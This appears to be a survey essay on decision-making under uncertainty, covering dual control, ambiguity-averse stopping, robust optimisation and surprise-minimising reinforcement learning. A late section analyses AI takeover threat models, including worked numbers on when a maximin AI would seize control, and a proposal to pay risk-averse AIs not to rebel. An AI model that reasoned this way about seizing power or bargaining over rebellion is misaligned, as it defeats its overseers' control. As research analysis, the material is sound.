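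Suppose $\alpha$ is 3 and the robot is at an offset of 1 with no useful data. The optimal input has mean zero and mean square $\alpha^2 x^2 = 9$. The robot can achieve this by tossing a fair coin to choose between steering by 3 and by −3. Ignoring gusts, it then lands either in the middle of its lane or 6 metres away, and from either result it learns which way to steer from then on. As evidence builds up, the robot favours the direction the data support. Halfway to the threshold in Rantzer's formula, it would choose that direction three times out of four. Past the threshold, it stops randomising and acts as if its best estimate were the truth, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*.

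Rantzer also simulated larger versions, in which the offset was a list of 10 or 100 numbers and the controller had to make one system follow another. The two systems matched after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps respectively, by which time the controller had enough data to estimate every direction. Its estimates then improved more slowly, because small errors provide little information.

A later paper, *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026), assumes that the controller knows how the system moves by itself but knows only bounds on how the input affects it. In its simulated example, the state consists of two numbers and, without input, grows by 10 percent per step in one direction and halves in another. The run starts close to the direction that halves, so there is little to correct at first, and the controller does nothing for three steps because exploring isn't yet worthwhile. At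 step 4 it randomises its input once, quickly learns the input's effect, and then switches to certainty equivalence. This is a single run with random noise, but the accompanying theorem covers the worst case.

### Why one controller probes and the other doesn't

Ho attributes the disagreement mainly to the objective. If the objective is the peak deviation, good steering afterwards can't make up for a probe that sends the robot 5.5 metres off course. A bad step can be worthwhile when losses are summed over time, because it can lead to many better ones.

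Rantzer's criterion, which adds up squared offsets, also penalises small errors that a peak ignores. Suppose $D = 3$, the true $a$ is 1, and a single gust of 0.25 is followed by calm. Ho's controller takes the midpoint, 0, as its estimate and does nothing, so the offset stays at 0.25. An offset that small is consistent with every value of $a$ between −3 and 3, since a gust could explain the difference, and the robot stays there forever. This is harmless by the peak standard, but the squared offsets add up without limit after one small gust, so this controller can't satisfy Rantzer's criterion for any $\gamma$.

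Ho describes the opposite failure, in a controller that adds ever larger probes at ever longer intervals. The number of steps on which it strays too far grows very slowly, so its average performance looks excellent, but there is no limit on how far it can stray.

The objective can't be the whole explanation, though, because only Ho's robot knows what its steering does; Rantzer's doesn't. Suppose the robot knows that $a$ is 3 but not whether $b$ is 1 or −1, and cares only about its peak offset. If it waits, a gust can push it to 1, and it then has to guess which way to steer, so its offset can reach at least 4. If it instead steers by 1.1 at the start, no gust can reverse its direction, so it learns $b$ at once and its peak is at most 2.1. Probing can therefore be right even for an agent that cares only about its worst moment.

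The robot can learn about $a$ from any offset, whatever its cause, but about $b$ only by steering. Rantzer gives this as a reason to focus on the input's effect. Ho, Matni and Doyle (2018), in *Passive-Aggressive Learning and Control*, had earlier studied the peak objective with both $a$ and $b$ unknown. Their controller learns little while the system stays near the middle. If disturbances push it out of that region for more than one step, the controller tries different steering strengths and directions until it has learnt enough to regain control. Ho, Matni and Doyle didn't find the lowest peak that any controller could guarantee.

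### Deciding when to stop collecting evidence

Economists have studied similar choices in which the agent pays for evidence and then makes a final decision. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) gives the example of a biotech executive seeking proof that a new drug works. Proof arrives at a random time if the drug works and never arrives if it doesn't, so a long wait without proof is evidence against the drug.

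To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose the right decision about the drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, each month of research subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, and proof takes a month on average if the drug works. An expected-value planner that starts at even odds lowers its estimate as time passes without proof. It drops the drug after 2.2 months, when the chance that it works has fallen to 10 percent and another day of research would subtract as much from the payoff as it is expected to add.

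Now suppose the agent is averse to ambiguity and thinks the initial chance is between 40 and 60 percent. It updates both ends of the range as time passes and judges each choice by the worse end. At the outset, its best plan is to give up after 2.1 months, which balances the risk of paying for research on a useless drug against the risk of dropping a good one.

But when that time comes, the agent no longer wants to stop. The range now runs from about 8 to 16 percent. The money already spent is gone, and the worst case for dropping the drug is that it has a 16 percent chance of working. So the agent continues until the top of the range falls to 10 percent, after 2.6 months. Ambiguity aversion lengthens the research here only because the agent can't commit to its plan.

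Suppose instead that the agent starts with a wider range, from 20 to 80 percent. If it could commit, it would still plan to stop after 2.1 months. Without commitment, its later self would continue for 3.6 months, which is a heavy loss if the drug doesn't work. An agent that foresees this may prefer to give up early. In the equilibrium that Auster and colleagues describe, it does so at random, initially at a rate of about 27 percent a month in this example. If no proof arrives, it has a 30 percent chance of dropping the drug within the first month and a half. If it gets past that stage, it continues for the full 3.6 months.

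The random stopping is a hedge, like tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's urn. It makes the agent's expected result the same whether or not the drug works. Always stopping at once wouldn't be stable, because the worst case would then be that the drug works, and the agent would want to continue.

Wider ambiguity therefore makes the agent more likely to stop early, but an agent that doesn't stop early continues for longer. An observer might see one agent give up hastily and another persist despite obvious failure, although both follow the same rule. Auster and colleagues find the same pattern when evidence arrives gradually instead of in a single breakthrough.

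*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) reaches a different result for an agent without this conflict, whose later choices always agree with its plan. The agent can pay to sample before betting on a colour from an ambiguous urn, or it can bet on a second urn with known odds. More ambiguity makes it sample for longer up to a cutoff, beyond which it doesn't sample at all. Once it has started sampling, it never ends up choosing the urn with known odds, because if that were the best choice later, it would have been the best choice at the start.

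So greater ambiguity can lengthen learning even when the agent has no trouble keeping to its plan. The sudden drop at the cutoff comes from the safe alternative, as with the known job in the earlier examples. The drug example has no such alternative because both decisions are risky.

### Trying an unfamiliar option

In the drug example, research has a known monthly cost. But when the agent can learn about an option only by using it, the trial exposes the agent to ambiguity, and an ambiguity-averse agent tends to spend less time learning. Pourbabaee's *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) studies a choice between a safe option with a known return and an unfamiliar one whose average return is either higher or lower. Problems of this kind are called *bandits*, after slot machines. One of his examples is a doctor choosing between an established treatment and a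 new one.

The agent assigns a definite probability to the unfamiliar option being good, but it doesn't know the distribution of the noise in the results. It has *multiplier preferences*, a softer version of maximin in which nature may choose any distribution for the noise but incurs a penalty for moving away from a benchmark. The smaller the penalty, the more averse the agent is to ambiguity.

A two-period version with ordinary maximin shows the basic effect. The safe option pays 1 per period. The unfamiliar one pays 0 or 2 on average, plus noise whose average may be −0.5 or 0.5. In the last period, learning has no further use, so an agent that took the noise to average zero would choose the unfamiliar option if the chance that it is good were above 50 percent. The maximin agent assumes the noise averages −0.5, so it requires a chance above 75 percent.

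In the first period the agent also values what it will learn, since it can return to the safe option if the results are poor. This gives it a reason to try the unfamiliar option at odds that wouldn't justify choosing it permanently. In the full model, which has no last period, the agent takes the value of learning into account at every moment. Pourbabaee finds that the agent still follows a cutoff rule, trying the unfamiliar option only while its probability of being good is high enough. The cutoff is higher for more ambiguity-averse agents, so they are less willing to start and quicker to give up.

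If the agent can consult an expert whose reports involve risk but no ambiguity, the cutoff rises further and the agent becomes more cautious still, probably because it no longer has to use the unfamiliar option to learn about it. The expert is most valuable when the agent would otherwise choose the unfamiliar option without strong evidence in its favour.

In Pourbabaee's model, the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans. At every moment it plans against nature's worst reply, and because it knows what that reply will be, it can update on a single probability. It is cautious because the payoffs are ambiguous, not because it fears how it will behave later.

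### Searching for a prize

In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) consider an agent that can pay to open boxes one at a time, then takes the best prize it has found or leaves with nothing. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, and the agent knows nothing about the odds. The maximin solution is trivial because every box is empty in the worst case, so the agent never opens one. This is another case in which a safe option makes information worthless to a maximin planner.

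Auster and Che therefore use minimax regret. Suppose there is one box, which costs 2 to open and may hold a prize worth 10. An agent that opens it with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $2q$ if the box is empty and $8(1-q)$ if it holds the prize. The agent minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at $q = 0.8$.

With more boxes, the agent also risks opening the wrong ones first. Auster and Che prove that a world with at most one prize is always among the worst. Extra prizes don't help someone who already knows where the cheapest one is, but they help the searcher, so removing them can only increase regret. When the boxes cost the same to open, the agent either leaves at once or opens them in random order until it finds a prize or runs out.

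The table gives the resulting chance that the agent starts searching, with the same prize and cost. The last column shows how often it would end up with a prize if each box in fact had an independent 30 percent chance of holding one.

| Number of boxes | Starts searching | Ends up with a prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 24% |
| 2 | 73% | 37% |
| 5 | 57% | 48% |
| 8 | 47% | 44% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 0% |

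Adding boxes improves the chance of finding something but also makes the agent less willing to start, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first. With ten boxes the agent leaves at once, even though one of them now certainly holds a prize in its worst case. It leaves because finding a single prize by random search would cost 11 on average, more than the prize is worth.

Auster and Che connect this with *choice overload*, in which shoppers who see more products sometimes buy less. An expected-value planner could ignore the extra boxes. Auster and Che suggest that a shop could encourage searching by recommending where to start, since the agent's main difficulty is not knowing which box to open first.

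These figures assume that the agent commits to its plan before opening any box. If it can reconsider after each box, it tends to search less than it originally planned. With two boxes, the agent plans to open the second whenever the first is empty. But if it minimises regret afresh after finding the first box empty, it faces the one-box problem again and opens the second box only 80 percent of the time.

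Foreseeing this raises the probability that the agent opens a first box from 73 to 82 percent, because the agent expects to waste less if both boxes are empty. In the drug example, foresight instead made the agent more willing to quit, because it expected to continue for too long. Auster and Che find that a large enough set of similar boxes discourages search even without commitment.

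## Models in which a decision can shrink the uncertainty

The agents in the previous section could learn about their surroundings but couldn't make them less uncertain. An agent that can intervene, by wedging the gate open or buying the device for the new job, faces a decision-dependent uncertainty set.

### Writing the decision into the set

Let $x$ be an intervention with price $c(x)$, let $y$ be the rest of the plan, and let $L(y,\xi)$ be the loss if the unknown disturbance turns out to be $\xi$. With $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for the uncertainty set that remains after the intervention, a maximin planner solves

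$$\min_{x,\,y}\left[c(x) + \max_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}(x)} L(y, \xi)\right].$$

If $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the same for every $x$, this is an ordinary robust problem and the planner has no reason to pay for anything.

Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, give the example of a driver who wants the shortest route from A to B. A road of normal length $d$ may turn out to have length $d(1 + 0.5\xi)$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and the roads' $\xi$ values add up to at most 1. One road could therefore be 50 percent longer than normal, or several could be longer by percentages that add up to 50. The driver can choose one road and reduce its maximum $\xi$ from 1 to 0.2.

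| Plan | Normal length | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A–C–B | 95 | 127 |
| A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| A–E–C–B, no cut | 95.3 | 127.3 |
| A–E–C–B, with C–B cut | 95.3 | 108.1 |

A driver who trusts the normal lengths takes A–C–B. A maximin driver who can't intervene takes the route with five roads, because none of them is long enough to make the worst case much worse. If the cut is available, the maximin driver uses it on C–B, which is 64 units long, and takes A–E–C–B. The intervention changes both the route and the guarantee.

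The cut removes only part of the risk, because nature can move the 0.8 it may no longer add to C–B to the road from E to C. That road is much shorter, so the worst case for this route falls by 19.2 units. Nohadani and Sharma don't put a value on the cut, but their figures imply that it is worth at most 110.15 − 108.1 = 2.05 units, because the driver already had a detour that guaranteed 110.15.

Planning is hard in general when the uncertainty set can depend on the decision. Nohadani and Sharma prove that robust linear problems then become NP-complete, even for sets that would be easy to handle if they were fixed. A designer may therefore leave interventions out of a planner to save computation, and the planner will then stay put or take detours whether or not it is averse to uncertainty.

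### The break-even price of control

Suppose the delivery robot has only one route, with an unknown delay of between 0 and 1 hour, and a repair would cut any delay to a fifth of its length. A maximin planner compares the worst cases, 1 hour and 0.2 hours, and would spend up to 0.8 hours on the repair. An expected-value planner who thinks all delays equally likely compares the averages, 0.5 and 0.1 hours, and would spend up to 0.4 hours. Since the repair and the possible delays are the same for both, aversion to uncertainty doubles the time a planner will spend to gain control.

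This result depends on the robot having no other route. If there were a second route with a known delay of 0.5 hours, the maximin planner would take it when it couldn't have the repair, so the repair would be worth only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 hours to it. The repair would still be worth 0.4 hours to the expected-value planner. In this example, aversion raises the value of control only if the known route's delay is more than 0.6 hours. If the delay is shorter, aversion lowers that value, because the robot can already deal with the disturbance well by avoiding it.

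A maximin planner with a single route would pay nothing for a repair that shortened most delays but left a one-hour delay possible, however much time it saved on average. A repair may also fail, as the device may, but all these prices are for one that is certain to work.

### Buying an observation or buying a repair

Nohadani and Sharma count medical tests among the ways to reduce uncertainty, alongside strengthening fragile roads before a disaster. But a test changes what a doctor knows and leaves the disease as it was. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, point out that models with a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ don't capture an agent's influence over the information it will have. They use a different formula, given here in simplified form:

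$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\bar\xi \in \Xi}\ \min_{y}\ \max_{\xi \in \Xi(w,\bar\xi)} L(w, y, \xi).$$

The agent first chooses $w$, the list of unknowns it will pay to observe. Nature then picks values $\bar\xi$ from the full set $\Xi$, and the agent sees the ones on its list and chooses its plan $y$. Finally, nature may change any value the agent didn't observe, as long as the result stays in $\Xi$. The set $\Xi(w,\bar\xi)$ contains every combination of values still possible at that stage.

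Nature's first move can be any element of $\Xi$, whatever the agent has chosen to observe, so choosing an observation can't rule out unfavorable values in advance. Observing helps only if the agent would act differently depending on what it sees. A repair shrinks the uncertainty set before nature moves, and it helps even an agent with a single fixed plan.

The table compares the two purchases for the delivery robot. The observation is a camera that shows the delay on the first route before the robot sets out. Each figure is the most hours the planner would give up for the purchase. In the last row, one route is clear and the other has a one-hour delay, but the robot doesn't know which. The expected-value planner assigns the two cases equal probability, and the maximin planner is allowed to randomize.

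| Second route | Maximin: camera | Maximin: repair | Expected value: camera | Expected value: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Known delay of 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Clear exactly when the first is blocked | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With no second route, the robot can't act on what the camera shows. A second route with a known delay of 0.5 plays the same role as the known job in the earlier example, so information again has no value to the maximin planner. The maximin planner prefers the camera to the repair only in the last row, because there the camera always leads it to a clear road.

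Many real observations require the agent to commit resources. Vayanos and colleagues describe an offshore oil company that learns the exact size of a reservoir only after it has built an expensive platform and started to drill. They also describe emergency services that send a few helicopters to survey damage and then follow one of a small number of rehearsed plans. The survey flights are useless if the teams have rehearsed only one plan.

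Deciding what to observe adds to the computation. *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization* (2026) uses a linear program to compute the value of any given choice of observations. The program's size grows only in proportion to the number of items, but the number of possible choices can double with each additional unknown.

### When more uncertainty means fewer observations

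Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, add optional observations to a robust MDP. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to accept a penalty to see which state it has reached. Nature knows both choices and picks the transition probabilities from given intervals. In their example, a drone in a windy corridor can ask a camera system for its exact position, which uses bandwidth.

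In one test case, the agent moves to one of two states and must then choose between two actions. The correct action gives a reward of 0.8 in one state and 1 in the other, and the wrong action gives nothing. Nature may choose any odds of reaching each state. If the agent will observe its state before acting, the worst nature can do is send it to the 0.8 state every time, so the agent gets at least 0.8. If it won't, the worst nature can do is send it to the 0.8 state with probability 5/9, so that either action gives only 0.44 on average. Observing the state is therefore worth up to 0.36 to the maximin agent.

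In a second case, the agent lands in a lucky or an unlucky state and can gamble or play safe. The gamble yields a reward of 1 in the lucky state and −1 in the unlucky one, the safe action yields 0 in both, and checking the state first lowers the reward by 0.2. If the chance of the unlucky state is at most 0.6, checking guarantees an average of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which beats playing safe. If the chance could be as high as 0.9, checking guarantees only −0.1, so the agent plays safe without checking. Higher uncertainty can therefore lead to fewer measurements, which Krale and colleagues call counterintuitive, though it follows the pattern of the earlier safe-option proof.

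Their agent can't calm the wind, but suppose it could pay for an intervention that lowered the maximum chance of the unlucky state from 0.9 to 0.6. Its guarantee would rise from 0 to 0.2, so it would pay up to 0.2. After the intervention, it would also start paying to observe. A maximin agent may therefore need some control before information is worth buying.

Krale and colleagues propose *measurement leniency* to restore observation without such an intervention. The agent still chooses its actions for the worst case but may take extra measurements if they would help under a less pessimistic model. This lowers its worst-case value by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, where $c$ is the measuring cost per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a simulated maze, agents with average or optimistic leniency did slightly worse than strictly robust ones when the real uncertainty was large, but better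 when it was smaller than planned for. In a larger drone simulation, leniency made no significant difference.

### Predictors that influence what they predict

Besides delays and bad luck, an agent may be uncertain about other people, who react to what it does. A bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt coined the term *performative prediction* for problems in which a prediction changes the behaviour it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later distinguished two ways for a predictor to do better, *learning* and *steering*.

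Let $E(a, b)$ be the average error of model $a$ on people as they behave when model $b$ is in use. If a company replaces model $m_0$ with $m_1$, its error falls by

$$\underbrace{E(m_0,m_0) - E(m_1,m_0)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{E(m_1,m_0) - E(m_1,m_1)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The learning term measures how much better the new model fits people as they were. The steering term measures how much closer people move to the new model's predictions once it is in use.

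Suppose a film service predicts whether a viewer will choose a thriller or a comedy, and viewers choose the thriller 60 percent of the time. The old model gives each film a 50 percent chance, for an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting the true 60 percent would lower the error only to 0.24. Suppose the service instead predicts a 90 percent chance of the thriller and shows that film first, and viewers then choose it 90 percent of the time. The error falls to 0.09. On viewers as they were, the new model's error would have been 0.33, which is worse than the old model's 0.25, so the learning term is −0.08. The steering term is +0.24, the drop from 0.33 to 0.09 that comes from changing what viewers choose.

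Here steering makes people more predictable because the company's loss measures prediction error. For a choice between two options, even the best forecast has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of one option, so the company can reduce this error further only by pushing $p$ towards 0 or 1. With a different loss, steering can have the opposite effect. For example, a navigation app designed to reduce travel time may spread drivers over more roads, which makes each driver's route harder to predict. A company that just refits its model to last month's data isn't steering on purpose, though its predictions may still change behaviour.

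None of this requires ambiguity aversion, which can even reduce the value of steering. Suppose the service knows nothing about $p$, and showing the thriller first would raise it to somewhere between 0.8 and 1. A maximin predictor can already guarantee an error of 0.25 by giving each film a 50 percent chance, since that forecast has the same error for every $p$. Steering lowers the guaranteed error to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. An expected-value predictor that treats all values of $p$ in each range as equally likely goes from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. The fifty-fifty forecast corresponds to the safe route, and it gives the ambiguity-averse predictor less reason to change its viewers.

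### Residual doubt and endless precautions

Some arguments about advanced AI use similar reasoning on a much larger scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a modest goal could lead a very capable AI to take over more and more resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it might still have miscounted or misremembered, so it can always become a little more certain by checking again. If nothing else matters to it, checking is always better than stopping, and it may keep building more equipment to check with.

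The argument works for an ordinary expected-value agent, without ambiguity aversion, but it assumes that precautions use up nothing the agent values. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent starts with a 1 percent doubt, and each check halves the remaining doubt but uses up one millionth of the value of success. The agent stops after 13 checks, because the next would lose more value than it gained. Bostrom would reply that an agent with only one goal has no reason to count that loss, and that designers may fail to give it one.

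Aversion to ambiguity changes these numbers little. A maximin agent who thinks its starting doubt could be anything from 0 to 1 percent plans for 1 percent and makes 13 checks, while an expected-value agent who thinks all those values are equally likely plans for 0.5 percent and makes 12. Even a maximin agent who can't rule out total failure makes only 19. If the possibilities an agent considers include a world where its memory is so unreliable that no check can help, maximin gives it no reason to check.

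Checking is also much safer than taking control of everything that might interfere. An AI that tries to seize power may fail, and its operators may then shut it down. Nobody has data on such attempts, so the odds are ambiguous. Cohen and Hutter's agent is wary of anything unprecedented, so it would probably not try.

But leaving things alone can be ambiguous too, as in the keyboard example. Suppose an AI cares only about whether its goal survives, and thinks the goal has a 30 to 80 percent chance if it seizes control and a 50 to 90 percent chance if it does nothing. A maximin agent compares the worst cases, 30 and 50, and does nothing. If the range for doing nothing widens to between 20 and 99 percent, the maximin agent compares 30 with 20 and tries to seize control, while an agent that goes by the midpoints, 55 and 59.5, still does nothing. So ambiguity about other people's intentions encourages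 a maximin agent to seize control, even though ambiguity about the takeover itself discourages it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the more general claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim, but shows that it often can't be used to predict what an agent will do, because without knowing the agent's goals one can't always say which option gives it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility and face known odds. Near-certain success would matter to a maximin agent too, since it would remove most of the ambiguity that makes a takeover unattractive.

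### Paying a cautious AI to cooperate

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that the right kind of caution would make AIs safer. They propose training AIs to be averse to *risk* over resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. If training also left such an AI with a goal its developers didn't intend, they could pay it to cooperate. Their running example has the utility function

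$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, however large $w$ becomes.

Suppose the AI believes a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, which would bring it almost unlimited wealth, and leaves it with nothing otherwise. If it cooperates, it expects its developers to keep their promise of payment with a probability of 51 percent. It cooperates if

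$$0.51\left(1 - e^{-0.01x}\right) > 0.5,$$

where $x$ is the payment. About 394 dollars is enough, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10 percent a year. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand nearly everything it could gain by rebelling. The deal works because the risk-averse AI cares mainly about the *chance* of getting a modest sum, and it fails if a successful rebellion seems more likely than payment.

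Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether such an AI would seize control to prevent disaster. Suppose there is an independent 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, which a successful rebellion would prevent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent if the AI rebels and 20 percent if it cooperates. But in 10.2 of those 20 percentage points, the AI has been paid and can spend the money on making the outcome slightly less bad. Under its utility function, 394 dollars' worth of improvement counts as removing about 98 percent of the harm. Cooperation is therefore as bad for the AI as a 9.998 percent chance of the full catastrophe, just under the 10 percent for rebellion.

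The AI might also seize control because human decisions make the long-run future unpredictable. In a version of the example where a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of this unpredictability raises the necessary payment only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth.

All these calculations use known probabilities, so they concern risk, not ambiguity. If the AI is also a maximin planner and thinks its developers will pay with a probability between 40 and 62 percent, it plans for 40 percent, and no payment is large enough to outweigh a 50 percent chance of successful rebellion. If the chance of payment is instead known to be 51 percent and the rebellion's chance of success is between 30 and 70 percent, the AI plans for 30 percent, and 89 dollars is enough. Ambiguity aversion could strengthen the proposal if the AI knows more about its developers' honesty than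 about its own chances, or defeat it if the AI knows less. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make public commitments and build a record of keeping them, which would help in both cases.

Critics object that the scheme may only delay a takeover until the AI is strong enough to be confident of success. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain extremely powerful AIs. They hope that weaker AIs will first accept payment to reveal any unintended goals and help with safety research.

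Another objection is that the developers themselves endanger the AI, since they might break their promise or become unable to pay. An AI could face this danger every day for years, but the danger of an escape attempt only once. One answer is that such an AI wants little more than a few hundred dollars, so it hardly considers anything beyond its next few payments. This is plausible at ten dollars a day, when the AI earns 400 dollars in 40 days. The objection is much stronger at the minimum wage of ten cents a day, because half of the promised value arrives after more than seven years.

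Critics also doubt that waiting is safe when other AIs may be gaining power. An AI that expected a rival to take over might see an early attempt of its own as less risky than waiting. The calculation about catastrophes resolves this objection only if the AI could use payment to soften the outcome, and a few hundred dollars would not protect it if the winner took everything.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether the training would work. Developers can offer an AI small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tests how far risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to higher ones. Thornley, who took part in that work, and MacAskill describe the carry-over to astronomically high stakes as substantial but imperfect. They also warn that an AI trained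 on gambles with stated odds might be risk-averse at a roulette table but not when considering rebellion, where the odds are unclear. To address this, they suggest paying AIs according to their results in ordinary training tasks, where nobody states the odds.

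## Experiments with artificial agents rewarded for predictability

Researchers have trained agents to prefer predictable surroundings, then watched whether they hide, investigate or take control. Most of these agents have no uncertainty set and don't plan for the worst case, so their behaviour isn't direct evidence of what maximin favours. But it does show how much an agent's surroundings determine whether caution makes it passive or active.

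### A reward for familiar states

An early example is SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, which Berseth, Geng and colleagues introduced in *SMiRL* (2019). The agent gets no points for playing a game well. Its reward at each step is

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the new state and $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a simple statistical model of the states seen so far in the same episode. A familiar state earns a high reward and an unusual one a low reward. The agent then adds the new state to the model's data and continues. In the basic version, the model starts afresh with each episode.

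Suppose the agent can see only a lamp, which is lit at random half the time. After ten steps, it has seen the lamp lit five times and dark five times. If it leaves the lamp alone, it earns about −0.69 per step, or about −63 over the next 90 steps. If it switches the lamp off for good, the first dark step also earns −0.69, but darkness becomes more familiar with every step, so the total is only about −13. If the lamp had been dark from the start, the agent could earn the maximum reward, zero, by doing nothing.

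SMiRL's policy takes the model's current parameters as input along with the state, because the best action depends on which states have become familiar. If the lamp had been lit for nine of the ten steps, the agent would do better to keep it lit than to switch it off.

The agent prefers predictability rather than being averse to ambiguity, since it would switch off the lamp even if it knew that the odds were exactly even. More specifically, SMiRL favors sameness, because its model records only how often each state occurs. The agent therefore still receives a reward of about −0.69 per step from a lamp that strictly alternates between lit and dark, even though that pattern is easy to forecast.

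### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

Berseth and colleagues first tried SMiRL on a small version of Tetris, with a 4-by-10 board and pieces made of three squares. The agent's model tracks how often each cell has been filled. If the pieces pile up, new patterns keep appearing on the board, while clearing rows keeps it mostly empty. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost games, matching an agent trained to avoid losing. Agents trained with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, built increasingly varied patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training went on.

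In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. SMiRL learned to dodge them, and the novelty seekers again got worse with training. The Tetris and Doom results are averages over six training runs with different random seeds.

A simulated two-legged robot gave similar results over twelve runs. When it started out sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a narrow pedestal, it kept its balance while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it. On a treadmill, it learned to jump forward to stay on longer, but it walked well only when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty. Robots rewarded only for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many ways to fall.

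SMiRL's success in the games depended partly on its designers preventing the agent from ending episodes early. In Doom, the agent tended to end the episode as soon as it could, because each restart returned it to a familiar scene, so Berseth and colleagues made its character invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, so they let the episode continue after a loss. An agent that prefers familiar states doesn't necessarily prefer to survive. The robot depended less on such measures. With episodes of fixed length, it still learned to avoid falls on the cliff and the pedestal, though it had difficulty on the treadmill.

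### Stable and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues argue that SMiRL learns useful skills only in unstable worlds, where disorder grows unless an agent prevents it. To measure instability, they compared the entropy, or variety, of the states reached by three agents: SMiRL, the novelty seeker RND, and an agent that acts at random. In an unstable world, random actions produce about as much variety as novelty seeking does, and only deliberate control can reduce it. Random actions produce little variety in a stable world, where an agent has to explore deliberately to reach a wider range of states.

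The table gives each trained agent's average entropy minus that of the random agent, over three runs. The last column adds the two differences, so a negative figure suggests an unstable world.

| Game | SMiRL | Novelty seeker | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | −56.9 | +11.3 | −45.6 |
| Doom: Defend the Line | −43.3 | −0.3 | −43.6 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | +1.9 | −8.3 |
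| Doom: Take Cover | −7.3 | +1.2 | −6.1 |
| Carnival | −23.1 | +20.4 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −4.7 | +1.1 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | +30.8 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 | +14.3 |

(These differences come from the entropies that Berseth and colleagues list for each agent. Their own summary gives −8.5 for Take Cover and 0.3 for River Raid, but no game changes sign.)

The gap is a rough guide because it depends on how well the agents trained as well as on the game. In River Raid, SMiRL ended up with more varied states than the random agent, so it evidently failed to learn the behavior it was rewarded for. In Gravitar, it reduced entropy by more than twice as much as in Tetris, but the gap is positive because the novelty seeker increased entropy even more. So a positive gap doesn't mean the agent had nothing to control.

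In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison by giving the same surprise-minimising reward to agents in two simple worlds, with five runs in each. In the first, butterflies flew about at random and disappeared if the agent touched them. The agent learned to catch them, without any specific reward for doing so, because each catch left one less thing moving. The second world was a maze where only the agent moved, and it learned to stand still. An agent with the opposite reward explored the maze and found the goal, but avoided the butterflies, which kept them moving.

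The same preference therefore led the agent to intervene in one world and stay inactive in the other, depending on whether the world generated surprises by itself and whether the agent could stop them. An observer who saw only the maze might wrongly conclude that the agent would never interfere with anything.

Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It learns to favour whichever objective makes its entropy differ more from a random agent's. On a small map, a random agent catches most of the butterflies, so the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. On a large map, where a random agent catches few, it learned to catch more than half. This agent is rewarded for affecting its surroundings, whether or not they become more predictable.

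### Accepting surprise now to avoid it later

In another of Berseth and colleagues' tasks, the haunted house, enemies chase the agent through the left side of a map. The enemies can't enter a safe room on the right, but the doors on the way there are in different places each episode. Looking for the doors exposes the agent to unfamiliar sights, which lowers its reward at first. The trained agent searched anyway and had far fewer surprises later.

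The SMiRL agent learned to reach the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been. Pessimistic learners also tend to need an added reason to explore, but the cause here is different. SMiRL's reward already favours the safe room over the long run, but without the bonus the agent doesn't explore enough to find it.

The agent probes its environment when it searches for the doors, but it then uses what it finds to hide where the enemies can't follow, leaving them as they are. So even an agent that plans far ahead and tolerates surprise along the way may be looking for somewhere to hide.

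### The dark-room objection

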